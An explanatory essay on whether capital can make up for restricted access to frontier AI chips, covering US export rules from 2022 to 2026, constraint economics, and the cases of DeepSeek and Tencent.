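# Can Money Substitute for Access to Frontier AI Chips?

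## Frontier chips, export controls and what makes a constraint bind

Developers of the most capable AI models train and run them on specialised chips. These chips are scarce, and US law restricts their sale to some of the companies that most want them. Nvidia, the leading supplier, designs its chips in California, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. Since October 2022, the US government has required a licence to export the more powerful chips to China, where several of the affected companies have a lot of money and strong researchers. Whether they can use those advantages to make up for missing chips is partly an empirical question. Answering it also requires defining what a chip contributes to a model and what it means for a shortage to hold a developer back.

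### What an accelerator does

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks. A neural network consists of very large arrays of numbers, called weights, and nearly all the work of training or running one is multiplying such arrays together. An accelerator does thousands of these multiplications at once, while a general-purpose processor does only a few. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single multiplication or addition. "Compute" means the amount of such calculation a developer has or uses.

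News reports usually give a developer's compute as a number of chips, which can be very misleading because chips differ in speed and memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, requires exporters seeking a US licence to supply several measurements of their product (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). One is total processing performance (TPP), which measures raw speed by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can do per second by the length in bits of the numbers involved. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000. The exporter must also state how fast the chip reads from its memory, how much memory sits beside the processor, and how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips.

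A chip can only work on numbers that have reached it from memory, so makers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right next to the processor. When a language model answers a question, it produces text piece by piece, and the chip rereads the model's weights for each piece, so memory often limits the speed. Training processes long stretches of text together, so the chip does more arithmetic with each number it fetches and raw computing speed matters more. Training also splits one job across thousands of chips that keep exchanging intermediate results, and slow links between them leave chips idle. Good software keeps more of the hardware busy.

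One line of arithmetic holds all of this:

compute = number of chips × peak speed of each × utilisation × running time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice. A thousand chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, deliver about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP when they run at 40 per cent utilisation for 100 days. If poor links or immature software cut utilisation to 20 per cent, they deliver half as much.

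Nvidia's H20 shows how much different measures of a chip's value can disagree. Nvidia designed it for China after the US government stopped sales of the stronger H100 and H800 in late 2023. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*, the H100 can be 3.3 to 6.69 times faster on the number formats common in AI. At those ratios, 10,000 H20s do as much arithmetic as about 1,500 to 3,000 H100s. Yet the H20 sold very well. John Moolenaar, the Republican who heads a House panel on China, pointed to its high-bandwidth memory, which suits it to running trained models. Chinese developers also preferred CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, to domestic alternatives.

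### Training, experiment and inference compute

Much of the compute used to train a model goes to pre-training, in which the model learns general patterns from an enormous body of text and images. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and is particularly sensitive to policies on access to compute. They describe post-training, which refines the model for particular uses, as moderately compute-intensive and highly labour-intensive. A developer with good staff and few chips should therefore find post-training easier than pre-training.

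Experiment compute is the compute a lab uses for research trials before the final training run. A researcher with an idea for a better design trains small models with and without the change, and most such ideas fail. The compute count for the final run excludes these trials, but a lab that cannot run them will find fewer improvements to use in that run.

Inference compute runs the finished model for users. It grows with the number of users and the length of each computation. Reasoning systems, which generate intermediate steps before answering, need more compute at the time of use, as Bengio and colleagues note, and also during training.

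A shortage can affect one of these uses without affecting another. A lab with plenty of H20s might serve its customers comfortably and still be unable to train a successor model. Early reactions to a US tightening in November 2026 roughly fit this pattern. In *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, Zhang Yi of the research firm iiMedia expected acute short-term pressure on the training of large language models. Jia Zijian, who founded an education technology company, saw minimal impact on firms that build applications, because very few of them train their own models. These were impressions from the first days after the rule, before anyone had measured its effects, but the nature of the work gives reason to expect the same split. A company can also move chips from one use to another. If it protects its training runs, the shortage may lead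 to slow service or restricted sign-ups without affecting the model itself.

### The export rules, October 2022 to May 2026

The controls began in October 2022, when the US government restricted exports of advanced chips to China. A year later it tightened the thresholds because designers such as Nvidia had engineered products to fall just below the old ones. HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO* reports that the October 2023 rules also extended to the Middle East and to overseas companies headquartered in China.

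Nvidia developed the H20 in response to those rules. The US government restricted its sale to China in April 2025 and began to license it again in July. In August the administration announced a plan under which Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers and give the government 15 per cent of the proceeds. Fortune (2025) reported that by the end of that month no regulation had put the plan into effect, and Nvidia had booked no H20 revenue from China in its latest quarter. The uncertainty was itself a problem for Chinese buyers, since it is hard to plan a data centre around a chip whose legal status changes twice in a few months.

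In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much stronger chip from Nvidia's Hopper generation. The rule that followed on 15 January 2026 replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the exporter to certify that the sale will not delay any order from a US customer, and that its total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States must test every shipment, so chips made in Taiwan first enter the country, where they incur a 25 per cent tariff. The buyer must screen its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

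The easier treatment applied only to chips bound for China and Macau. A Chinese company that wanted the same H200s for a subsidiary in Singapore still faced a presumption of denial. Chinese-owned firms abroad had needed a licence since November 2023. In January 2025 the Biden administration folded that requirement into a worldwide licensing scheme, and that May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the scheme, which left sellers asking whether the older requirement had lapsed too. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China still needs a licence wherever it operates. The guidance concerned who receives the chips, so Chinese developers could still rent capacity from foreign owners. A further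 rule restricted such rentals in November 2026.

### What sales of the H200 came to

US export approvals led to few chip deliveries to China. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* summarises licensing figures published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies sought permission to ship 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, about a quarter. None had arrived by May. In July, a Commerce official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few.

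Nvidia's accounts also support this. In the quarter to 26 July, H200 sales to customers in China made up less than 1 per cent of data-centre revenue of $89 billion, finance chief Colette Kress told investors on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). That is less than $890 million. In the quarter to 25 October, licensed Hopper products brought in $2.4 billion, roughly 2 per cent of the total revenue Nvidia had forecast for that quarter. Nvidia did not disclose how much of this came from the H200 (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*).

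On 17 November 2026 Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's board reinstated her predecessor, Jensen Huang, on 23 November, and The Business Times' *Nvidia’s Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* still listed the halt among the changes awaiting him.

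Large-scale imports needed approval from Beijing as well as Washington. Beijing wants Chinese companies to depend less on US technology, and it withheld approval. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong as a result, and that several big Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. The Hong Kong figure seems inconsistent with Nvidia's revenue from China, which was at most $3.3 billion over the two quarters. Spread over 600,000 chips, that would be about $5,500 each, far below what a processor of this class sells for. Either most of that stock did not yet count as sales to China or the estimate is too high.

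Even a buyer who received H200s was still behind the frontier. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's Rubin family, and the US government never agreed to sales of Blackwell, the generation in between, as the Bloomberg report *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* in The Straits Times noted.

### When a constraint binds

A purchase limit of 10,000 chips has no effect on a lab that can afford only 5,000. Economists call a constraint binding when relaxing it would raise output, while adding more of the other inputs would raise output little or not at all.

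Suppose a lab has $600 million, an accelerator costs $50,000 installed, and the rules allow the lab 6,000 of them. Its money would pay for 12,000. The number it ends up with is the smaller of the two:

chips = min(budget ÷ price, cap) = min(12,000, 6,000) = 6,000

Only the cap binds, because the lab spends $300 million on the 6,000 chips it is allowed and has another $300 million that it cannot spend on more. If its budget rose by half, to $900 million, it could afford 18,000 chips but would still get 6,000. If the cap rose by half instead, it would get 9,000 and could pay for them from its existing budget.

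Buyers can usually get around real restrictions to some extent. Suppose a broker or a foreign data centre supplies equivalent capacity at $150,000 a chip, three times the list price. The lab can then spend its idle $300 million on 2,000 more chips, for 8,000 in all, and a further $300 million would buy another 2,000. Extra money helps again, but less than it would without restrictions. Raising the budget by 50% yields 25% more chips, whereas an unrestricted buyer would get 50% more.

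| | Budget | Cap at list price | Chips, no other seller | Chips, with a seller at triple price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $600m | 6,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| Budget up by half | $900m | 6,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Cap up by half | $600m | 9,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Once another seller offers chips at a higher price, permission to buy at list price has a dollar value. Permission to buy one more chip at list price saves the lab $100,000, so a chip that costs $50,000 is worth $150,000 to it. Economists call the $150,000 the shadow price. Permission to buy 3,000 more chips is worth $300 million, which is why the last two rows of the table end at the same number. But if the more expensive seller has only 2,000 chips, the lab can get no more than 8,000, and extra money again buys no more chips.

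The premium a buyer will pay depends on its next-best option. Moolenaar reasoned similarly when he argued that the H20 should be compared with the most powerful chip China could produce at scale, not with the best American chips. He said the H20 was well ahead of that Chinese chip.

Extra chips also add little to a lab's output when the binding constraint is a shortage of something else, such as data, electricity or capable researchers.

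### Too little money, no permission, too little supply

It is hard to tell from outside why a lab lacks chips. It may have too little money, in which case a loan would solve the problem. Kress said in August 2026 that the leading AI labs were growing faster than their balance sheets and credit could support. Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in them and enlisted six large investment firms to set up financing platforms for more than $500 billion of outside capital. Nvidia profits when its customers can borrow, so it has an incentive to describe their problem as a financial one, but it has also risked a lot of its own money on that description being right.

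A lab may instead lack permission to obtain chips. The companies that applied for 3.4 million chips presumably expected to pay for them, and the refusals were unrelated to their ability to pay. Even when the US granted a licence, Beijing could still refuse the import. Money helps such a buyer only to the extent that a more expensive alternative exists, whether legal or illegal.

Alternatively, the world may make too few chips. Manufacturing capacity, advanced packaging and memory have all struggled to keep pace with demand, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence, cited in ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Nvidia expected its revenue to grow by about 70 per cent in its fiscal year 2028. It said that customers' forecasts pointed to higher growth, but warned that supply would remain a bottleneck at least until the end of that year. A rich buyer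 can still get chips by ordering earlier or bidding higher, but somebody else then goes without, so money cannot solve the problem for every company until new capacity opens.

One of these obstacles can create another. Under the January 2026 rule, an exporter can't get permission to sell a chip to China unless it shows that US customers have enough of it, so a shortage in the US also creates a legal barrier to export.

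### Effective compute

Better methods offer a way round each of these obstacles. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, and effective compute combines the two:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose the lab with 8,000 chips finds methods that reach the same result with a third less compute. Its efficiency rises by a factor of 1.5, so it can now do work that would have taken 12,000 chips before, which is the number its $600 million would have bought in an open market.

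The formula overstates the lab's progress if the question is who leads. If a rival with 12,000 chips adopts the same methods, it has the equivalent of 18,000, and the ratio between the two labs is the same as before either improved. The number of chips and the efficiency of the methods may not be independent either, since finding better methods takes experiments that need chips. The size of the gains in practice has to be measured.

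### Four signs of a binding constraint

Outsiders rarely see which limit a company faces, but the lab's unspent budget under the hard cap suggests one sign to look for. A company in that position may report capital spending below plan while its managers complain that they cannot get chips. A large cash balance alone proves little, because firms hold money back for many reasons.

When buyers get restricted chips despite the controls, they pay more than the list price. A world shortage also raises prices for everyone, so the useful comparison is between what restricted and unrestricted buyers pay for the same chip at the same time. The 25 per cent tariff on H200s bound for China is a premium of this kind, set by a government. The volume of applications suggests that many buyers would have paid it, although applying takes little effort and a company that expects to receive only a fraction of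 its request has reason to ask for more.

Costly workarounds are harder to fake. A company may rent capacity in another country or rewrite its software for a less mature chip, and the extra expense it accepts is a lower bound on what direct access would have been worth to it. This inference fails if the company had other reasons for the workaround. Beijing has been encouraging technology companies to use domestic processors, and if a company switches for that reason, its extra spending is little evidence of what the US rules cost it.

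The best evidence that chip access constrains a lab is that its models improve faster after it gains chips, or its releases slip after it loses them, while its money and staff stay much the same. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* reported that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in November 2026 that the new US rule would probably affect training timelines for the company's next models. That was a forecast, and only the later releases can confirm it. Steady progress would not refute it, because a lab can become more efficient and improve its output while the cap still binds. Nobody can observe how the same lab would have done with more chips, so it has to be compared with rivals that had them.

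## DeepSeek: strong researchers, efficient models and few chips

DeepSeek is the best-known case of an AI company with money and strong researchers but few chips. Liang Wenfeng founded it in Hangzhou in 2023 with backing from his quantitative hedge fund, High-Flyer, and it took no outside capital until 2026. It releases its models for anyone to download and publishes papers on its methods, so other engineers can check many of its claims.

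DeepSeek started with a lot of chips by Chinese standards, but it was short of them compared with the American labs it wanted to match. High-Flyer set up an AI company in 2019 and spent about 200 million yuan on Firefly I, a cluster of 1,100 chips. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), an article in the Chinese business publication 暗涌Waves, reports that it raised its investment to 1 billion yuan for a second cluster two years later, before the first US export controls. The journalist Lily Yu described DeepSeek as the only Chinese company outside the technology giants with a reserve of 10,000 Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100.

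### Three ways to save compute

A language model reads and writes text in short pieces, or tokens. A conventional model uses all its weights for every token. DeepSeek instead uses a mixture of experts, a design that splits much of the network into many smaller blocks called experts. For each token, a small router scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024), V3 has 671 billion weights and uses about 37 billion of them for each token.

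The arithmetic for each token grows with the number of weights it passes through, so V3 does about one-eighteenth of the work of a conventional model of the same total size. This comparison somewhat overstates the reduction in computation, because a conventional model with 671 billion weights would probably be more capable than V3. All 671 billion weights must also be kept in memory across many chips, and each token must be sent to whichever chip holds its expert. DeepSeek had H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips, so it had to schedule the work to keep chips calculating while data moved between them.

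A different method reduces the memory a model needs while it answers. To produce each token, the model uses a mechanism called attention to draw on the earlier ones. It keeps two lists of numbers for each earlier token: a key, used to find the relevant tokens, and a value, which holds the information taken from them. Storing these lists avoids recalculating them at every step, but the memory they take up grows with the length of the text and the number of users. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, introduced with V2 in May 2024, stores one much shorter list for each token, from which the model can recover what it needs. Yu reports that this cut the memory to between 5 and 13 per cent of what the usual design takes. A chip could then hold between about 77 and 200 long conversations in the space that once held ten.

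DeepSeek also did much of V3's training arithmetic with 8-bit rather than 16-bit numbers. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, against 65,536 for a 16-bit one, but it needs half the memory and takes half as long to move, and an H800 can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second. Rounding errors can build up over a long run and spoil the model, so DeepSeek's engineers gave each small block of numbers its own scale, which kept one very large number from causing many others to be rounded to zero. They also kept the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. TPP, the US measure of chip performance, does not reflect the gain in speed, because doubling the speed while halving the length of the numbers leaves TPP unchanged.

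The savings soon appeared in prices. DeepSeek charged 1 yuan per million tokens for V2, about one-seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and Liang told Yu that this left a small profit. A company can sell at a loss, so a low price alone is weak evidence of efficiency, but later figures also suggest that DeepSeek's costs were low. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* cites an analysis from February 2025 in which DeepSeek put average daily revenue from its reasoning model R1 at $562,027 and its profit at 545 per cent of cost. The cost was therefore about $87,000 a day, enough to pay for around 1,800 chips at $2 an hour each, at a time when DeepSeek was serving many new users. The revenue was partly notional, because DeepSeek gave much of the service away, but that does not change the estimate of how many chips it used.

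These methods give DeepSeek only a temporary advantage over its rivals, because it publishes them. Liang told Yu that the company lost nothing by publishing and that its real protection was a team able to keep innovating.

### What the $5.6 million covers

The best-known number about DeepSeek is the roughly $5.6 million that it quoted for training V3. OKDiario's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* (2026) sets out what lies behind it: 2,048 H800s and almost 2.8 million chip-hours. The arithmetic is simple:

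2.8 million chip-hours × $2 per chip-hour = $5.6 million

Using 2,048 chips for 2.8 million chip-hours takes about 57 days. The $2 is an assumed rental price, although DeepSeek builds its own clusters. A rental price includes a share of the purchase cost and electricity, but only for the hours of the job. It is a fair way to cost one training run, but it does not show how much money a company needs before it can start one.

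Firefly I, which cost about 182,000 yuan per chip, gives a rough estimate of the hardware cost. At that rate, 2,048 chips would cost about 370 million yuan, or $55 million, ten times the quoted cost of the run. The actual cost was probably higher, since H800s are more expensive than the chips of 2019.

The $5.6 million also omits salaries and, as OKDiario points out, the experiments that came before the final run. Those experiments matter because V3's savings came from research into which router settings worked and how far the precision could fall before training broke down. DeepSeek has not published what that research cost. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 in *Nature* reported a cost of $294,000, but that covers only the training added to V3, which anyone repeating the work would need first.

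Sources disagree about how much hardware DeepSeek had for this work. The introduction to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an English translation of Yu's 2024 interview, gives chip analyst Dylan Patel's guess that DeepSeek had access to more than 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. A transcript attributed to Liang gives about 20,000 "H-equivalents" in May 2026, most of which had arrived within the previous month or two. That would leave fewer than 10,000 before the spring of 2026. The two figures could both be right only if many of Patel's chips were H20s, since 50,000 H20s do as much arithmetic as 7,500 to 15,000 H100s.

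A budget of $5.6 million is also enough only if the chips are for sale. The US government stopped H800 exports to China in late 2023, so a Chinese newcomer with that much money a year later could not have ordered the same hardware from Nvidia. DeepSeek could do the run at that price because it already had the chips.

### Breakthrough or trend?

In January 2025, investors treated V3 and R1 as a sharp break from earlier AI costs. Fortune (2025) reported that the shock wiped more than $1 trillion off the market value of US companies, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen spoke of an "AI Sputnik moment". If a little-known team could match the leaders for a few million dollars, American labs were spending far too much and the export controls had failed. Some people doubted DeepSeek's figures altogether.

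Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American lab Anthropic, accepted the figures for the sake of argument but rejected the conclusion. In his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of capability normally falls by about a factor of four a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a few tens of millions of dollars nine to twelve months before he wrote the essay, and he considered it still better than V3. Ordinary progress since then would have made a model of Sonnet's quality three to four times cheaper to train. Amodei allowed another factor of two because V3 was weaker, so a cost one-eighth of Sonnet's would have been on trend. Eight times $5.6 million is about $45 million, which fits the range he gave for Sonnet. On this reading, V3 continued an existing trend, and the surprise was that a Chinese company had reached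 that point first.

Amodei had reasons to play down a competitor, and he argued for stronger export controls in the same essay. But Liang had said something similar six months earlier, when it would have suited him to say the opposite. He told Yu that V2 was quite ordinary by the standards of American innovation. He thought it had surprised so many people in Silicon Valley because a Chinese company had joined in as an innovator.

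The trend reading fits the cost figures better. Investors compared the price of one training run with the entire budgets of American companies, which also cover research, staff and serving hundreds of millions of users. Still, the trend is made up of particular improvements, and DeepSeek produced some of them itself. One AI researcher told Yu that hardly anyone had successfully modified attention since its invention. Even with restricted chips, DeepSeek had kept up with the efficiency gains of much richer labs.

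But to make up for the missing chips, DeepSeek would have to improve faster than its rivals and keep its methods from spreading to them.

### What Liang said in 2024 and 2026

In the July 2024 interview, Yu asked Liang whether he planned to raise capital. Liang said he had no such plans in the short term and that money had never been DeepSeek's problem: "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." This was a plain statement from a founder that money could not buy what his company needed. He was speaking only about DeepSeek, which had a rich hedge fund behind it and, at the time, modest ambitions for its products.

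He had other explanations for the wider gap between China and the United States. He estimated that the best Chinese developers needed twice as much compute as the best in the world because their model design and training methods were weaker, and twice as much again because they got less out of their data. Together, these meant they needed four times the compute, so 10,000 chips in China would do the work of 2,500 in the leading labs. More H100s would not remove this handicap, because it comes from missing knowledge. He also told Yu that Chinese innovation lacked confidence and an understanding of how to organise talented people, but definitely did not lack capital.

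Two years later, Liang appears to have attributed all the differences between China and the US in talent, models and applications to computing power. *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, Zhang's report for the Chinese financial news service Yicai, quotes minutes of an investor meeting in which he makes this claim. He said there was almost no gap in people, because those who went abroad and those who stayed came from the same pool. Chinese researchers had less experience, he said, only because they had fewer chips to experiment with.

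Nobody has confirmed that he said this. The source is a PDF that began to circulate in July 2026. The Chinese business site Huxiu published a copy, *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), with a note saying that the file dates the meeting to 20 May and that the text came from speech recognition and AI editing, without speaker labels. Huxiu's editors had no recording to check it against and warned that names and numbers might be wrong. The many reports about the meeting seem to rely on this same document, so they do not corroborate one another.

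Some errors are easy to find. In a fuller copy, Gelonghui's *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文(完整版)*, Liang tells investors that DeepSeek cannot afford to "call" the largest models. A digest of the same text, iFeng's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), has "train" instead, which differs by one Chinese character and makes much more sense.

Indirect evidence suggests that the document reflects a real meeting. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek suspended its second funding round within days of the leak. People familiar with the matter said this was partly because the online reports of Liang's comments had frustrated him. He therefore probably said something of the kind, but this does not confirm any particular number in the document.

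Liang says in the transcript that DeepSeek achieved its results with about one-twentieth of American compute. In a single passage, as iFeng reproduces it, he puts the lag behind the United States at 12 months, then 12 to 18 months, then 6 to 12 months and finally, to put it simply, two years. Zhang reports only the estimate of 12 to 18 months. Liang may have had different capabilities in mind or corrected himself as he spoke, but the text does not show which. It is also unclear whether the one-twentieth refers to a single training run or to all the chips a company owns. Converting the compute ratio into a lag also depends on how quickly methods improve, which researchers have tried to measure separately.

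His audience is another reason for caution. Liang was talking to investors in a company that wanted to buy more chips, and such a company benefits if investors believe that it lacks only chips. But he also told them that their money would not be enough to match the largest American models, and he seems unlikely to have invented a claim that could discourage them from investing.

### A budget that was hard to spend

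DeepSeek's first outside funding round closed shortly after the meeting. Zhang puts the round at more than 50 billion yuan, or $7.4 billion, at a valuation of about 367.5 billion yuan before the new money. Liang himself contributed 20 billion yuan. The other investors included Tencent, the battery maker CATL and the Chinese government's AI investment fund.

According to the transcript, Liang wanted to turn the money into chips as fast as he could, because cash in the bank earned about 2 per cent a year, whereas an Nvidia chip paid for itself in ten months. He would be delighted if DeepSeek spent everything within half a year, but he did not expect it to, because there were too few chips to buy. In Gelonghui's copy, he says that spending 20 billion yuan (about $3 billion, or 40 per cent of the round) in 2026 would be a superb result for the purchasing department.

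DeepSeek looks very much like the lab with idle money under a hard cap. It hopes to spend 40 per cent of its new capital on chips and would like to spend all of it on them, so it would gain little in the short term from raising more. The shortage also affects the size of its models. In the transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek works out how large a model it can train from the chips it has, and that it has never reached a size at which a larger model stops being better.

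The cap was somewhat flexible, though. He was willing to pay a premium for chips, but not a very high one, and his stated policy was to buy as many as he could get at a reasonable price. By his own figures, DeepSeek could have paid several times the list price and still made money, leaving aside electricity and other running costs. iFeng reports that he writes off Nvidia chips over five years, and a chip that earns back its price every ten months earns six times its price in that time.

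This is probably because the calculation works only for chips that serve paying customers. Liang also told investors that income from businesses would ultimately depend on demand, and that compute was not limiting it. He thought further price cuts would bring in few new users because everyone could already afford the service. The shortage therefore affects DeepSeek's training and experiments much more than its inference. Chips for research may be worth even more in the long run, but they have earned no revenue after ten months, which makes a high premium harder to justify.

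The source of the recent deliveries is unclear. No H200s sold under the new US licences had reached China by May 2026, so the machines that arrived that spring must have been something else, perhaps H20s or resold chips. ChinaTalk quotes Liang as saying that China's internet giants needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". "Noncompliant" might refer to US export rules or to Beijing's wish that companies buy domestic processors. If he said this, DeepSeek had a source of supply that its larger rivals were less able to use. DeepSeek was also working with Huawei to run its models on Ascend chips.

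DeepSeek's access to chips could still get worse. Reuters reported in July that the US government has held off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to a trade blacklist to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

### What the chip shortage does not explain

Several of Liang's remarks in the transcript do not fit his claim that every difference comes down to compute. He says Chinese companies lack compute because they cannot buy the chips and because they invest much less capital than American companies. The export rules cause the first problem. The second is a lack of money, or of willingness to spend it, and would remain if Washington lifted every restriction.

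DeepSeek lacked capital partly by choice. Reuters describes its 2026 funding round as the reversal of a years-long policy of turning outside investors away. DeepSeek raised a record sum for a first round by a Chinese technology company, and within weeks it was negotiating for at least 10 billion yuan more at a valuation of at least 480 billion yuan, as Fan and Li report. It was also preparing to list its shares. Investors would presumably have supplied money earlier if Liang had asked, though perhaps not on this scale.

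For the largest models, money seems to be a constraint as well. Liang estimated that the biggest American models have about 800 billion active weights (the weights a model uses for each token) and the biggest Chinese ones have tens of billions. American labs do not publish this figure, so his estimate is hard to check. He thought that training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and that DeepSeek could not afford it even with the whole 50 billion yuan.

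Fifty billion yuan for 50,000 chips is 1 million yuan, or about $148,000, per chip. If that would not be enough, either a GB300 with its share of the data centre costs a Chinese buyer more, or Liang was counting other expenses. He did say that the 50,000 chips were for training alone, not the research beforehand. He added that DeepSeek could force through such a run but not prepare for it properly. So extra money would do little for DeepSeek at its present size, because it cannot find enough chips, but the company would need far more money and chips to build at the American scale.

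Another problem is labelled data, the examples that people write or mark by hand to teach a model to do a task well. These matter a great deal in post-training. In the question session, translated by The Low Down (2026), a newsletter on Asian technology companies, an investor asks whether DeepSeek will spend more on post-training after the round. Liang replies that the gap with American labs is mainly in high-quality labelling, where the bottleneck is time. He says that OpenAI and Anthropic started earlier, while Chinese developers have worked on it seriously for only half a year. He adds that more money or chips would not speed it up, and that he expects China to handle the problem fairly well within a year.

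He gave a different account earlier in the same session. He said DeepSeek could not pay for as much high-quality labelling as its American rivals because it had less capital, and labelling cost as much in China as in the United States. About half of its core researchers were labelling data themselves, which took time they might otherwise have spent finding more efficient methods. The two answers could both be true if money was the obstacle before the round and the speed of hiring and training labellers became the obstacle after it. He did not name chips as the cause in either answer.

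He also told an investor that he had no need to divide resources between safe projects and open questions, because free exploration needs ideas and very few chips. This seems to conflict with his argument that Chinese researchers have fallen behind because they cannot run enough experiments.

The history of DeepSeek's attention design suggests how both could be true. A young researcher had the idea after studying how earlier designs had evolved, which took next to no compute. Liang told Yu that DeepSeek then put together a team that spent months getting it to work. A lab may need no compute to come up with an idea, but it needs compute for the experiments that show whether the idea works. ChinaTalk reports that DeepSeek's researchers can spend about half their time on projects they choose, as long as compute is available. A lab with few chips can therefore have as many ideas as its rivals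 but take longer to find out which ones work.

People may matter more to Liang than his headline claim implies. In Gelonghui's copy, he calls the stability of the team DeepSeek's only core interest and its greatest risk. He says the company is certain to reach artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human abilities, as long as nobody leaves. He adds that neither money nor resources are a problem, and that a shortage of anything other than people can delay the company by a year or so but cannot stop it. Shortly afterwards, he tells the same investors that resources are the one thing separating DeepSeek from the Americans.

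In these remarks, the founder suggests that whether DeepSeek succeeds depends on its researchers, while chips affect how soon. That is more plausible than the slogan about compute, though his certainty of success rests only on his confidence in the team. It also explains why he raised $7.4 billion after saying that money was never the problem. The round gave employees valuable share options, which he told investors had greatly reduced the risk of their leaving. Capital therefore helped DeepSeek keep the staff it needed, even though chips were hard to get.

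The 2026 chip deliveries partly test his claim. If compute explains the gap, DeepSeek's models should catch up noticeably once its researchers have had time to use the new chips. But that year DeepSeek also gained billions in capital, tied its staff more closely to the company and began labelling data on a large scale, so faster progress could come from any of these changes.

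## Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance and the Gulf states: rich buyers without free access

DeepSeek got new capital and chips at almost the same time, but China's big internet companies had money all along. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat and earns much of its income from video games, is listed in Hong Kong and reports both its planned and actual spending to investors. Comparing the two could reveal money that Tencent had budgeted but could not spend.

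### Tencent's unspent budget in 2025

In March 2025 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the company's capital spending, which covers long-lived assets such as chips, servers and buildings, would rise from 12 per cent of revenue in 2024 to the "low teens", with AI as a key focus (RTÉ, 2025). Tencent spent 79.2 billion yuan in 2025, or 10.5 per cent of its revenue of 751.8 billion, according to its annual results. If "low teens" meant 13 per cent, Tencent had planned to spend about 98 billion yuan and fell short by almost 19 billion, or $2.6 billion.

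Tencent ended the year with 494.9 billion yuan in cash, more than six times its capex, or 107.1 billion after subtracting its debts. It had also spent about HK$80 billion during the year buying back its own shares. In March 2026, according to am730's *騰訊去年純利升15.9%至2248億人幣* (2026), Lau said that trouble buying AI chips and memory had left more cash for dividends and buybacks, and that Tencent would always buy chips first if it could get them. Tencent's position was much like that of the lab with idle money under a hard cap.

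Tencent's spending fell from 46.6 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 to 32.6 billion in the second, after the US government restricted the H20 in April. On Tencent's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call*, an analyst asked whether the lower spending reflected chip supply, a change of strategy or lower expectations of demand. An executive said it was chip supply and ruled out the other two. Export rules were only part of the supply problem, though, since Lau also mentioned memory, which was scarce worldwide.

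It is less clear that the shortage held back Tencent's models. On the same call, management said that the company had enough chips for its own use and that the shortage limited what it could rent to cloud customers. Sun, writing for the Chinese business site TMTPost, quotes Lau as saying that cloud revenue would have grown faster without the shortage. *Tencent's Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains* (Zhang and Zheng, 2025) reports that Lau also described Tencent's stock of top chips as "adequate for ongoing training runs". Asked how Tencent would improve Hunyuan, its language model, management talked about hiring researchers and rebuilding the systems used to prepare data and train. Tencent soon put Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, in charge of the model.

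In 2025 the chip shortage limited Tencent's purchases and its cloud sales, while management looked to people and software for a better model. Executives had some reason to play down the shortage's effect on research, because an analyst had just asked whether Tencent might lose the market for AI applications to companies that spent more.

### What changed in 2026

Tencent's spending then rose very fast:

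| Period | Capex (billion yuan) | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 46.6 | 7.8 |
| July to December 2025 | 32.6 | 5.4 |
| January to June 2026 | 84.7 | 14.1 |
| July to September 2026 | 81.4 | 27.1 |

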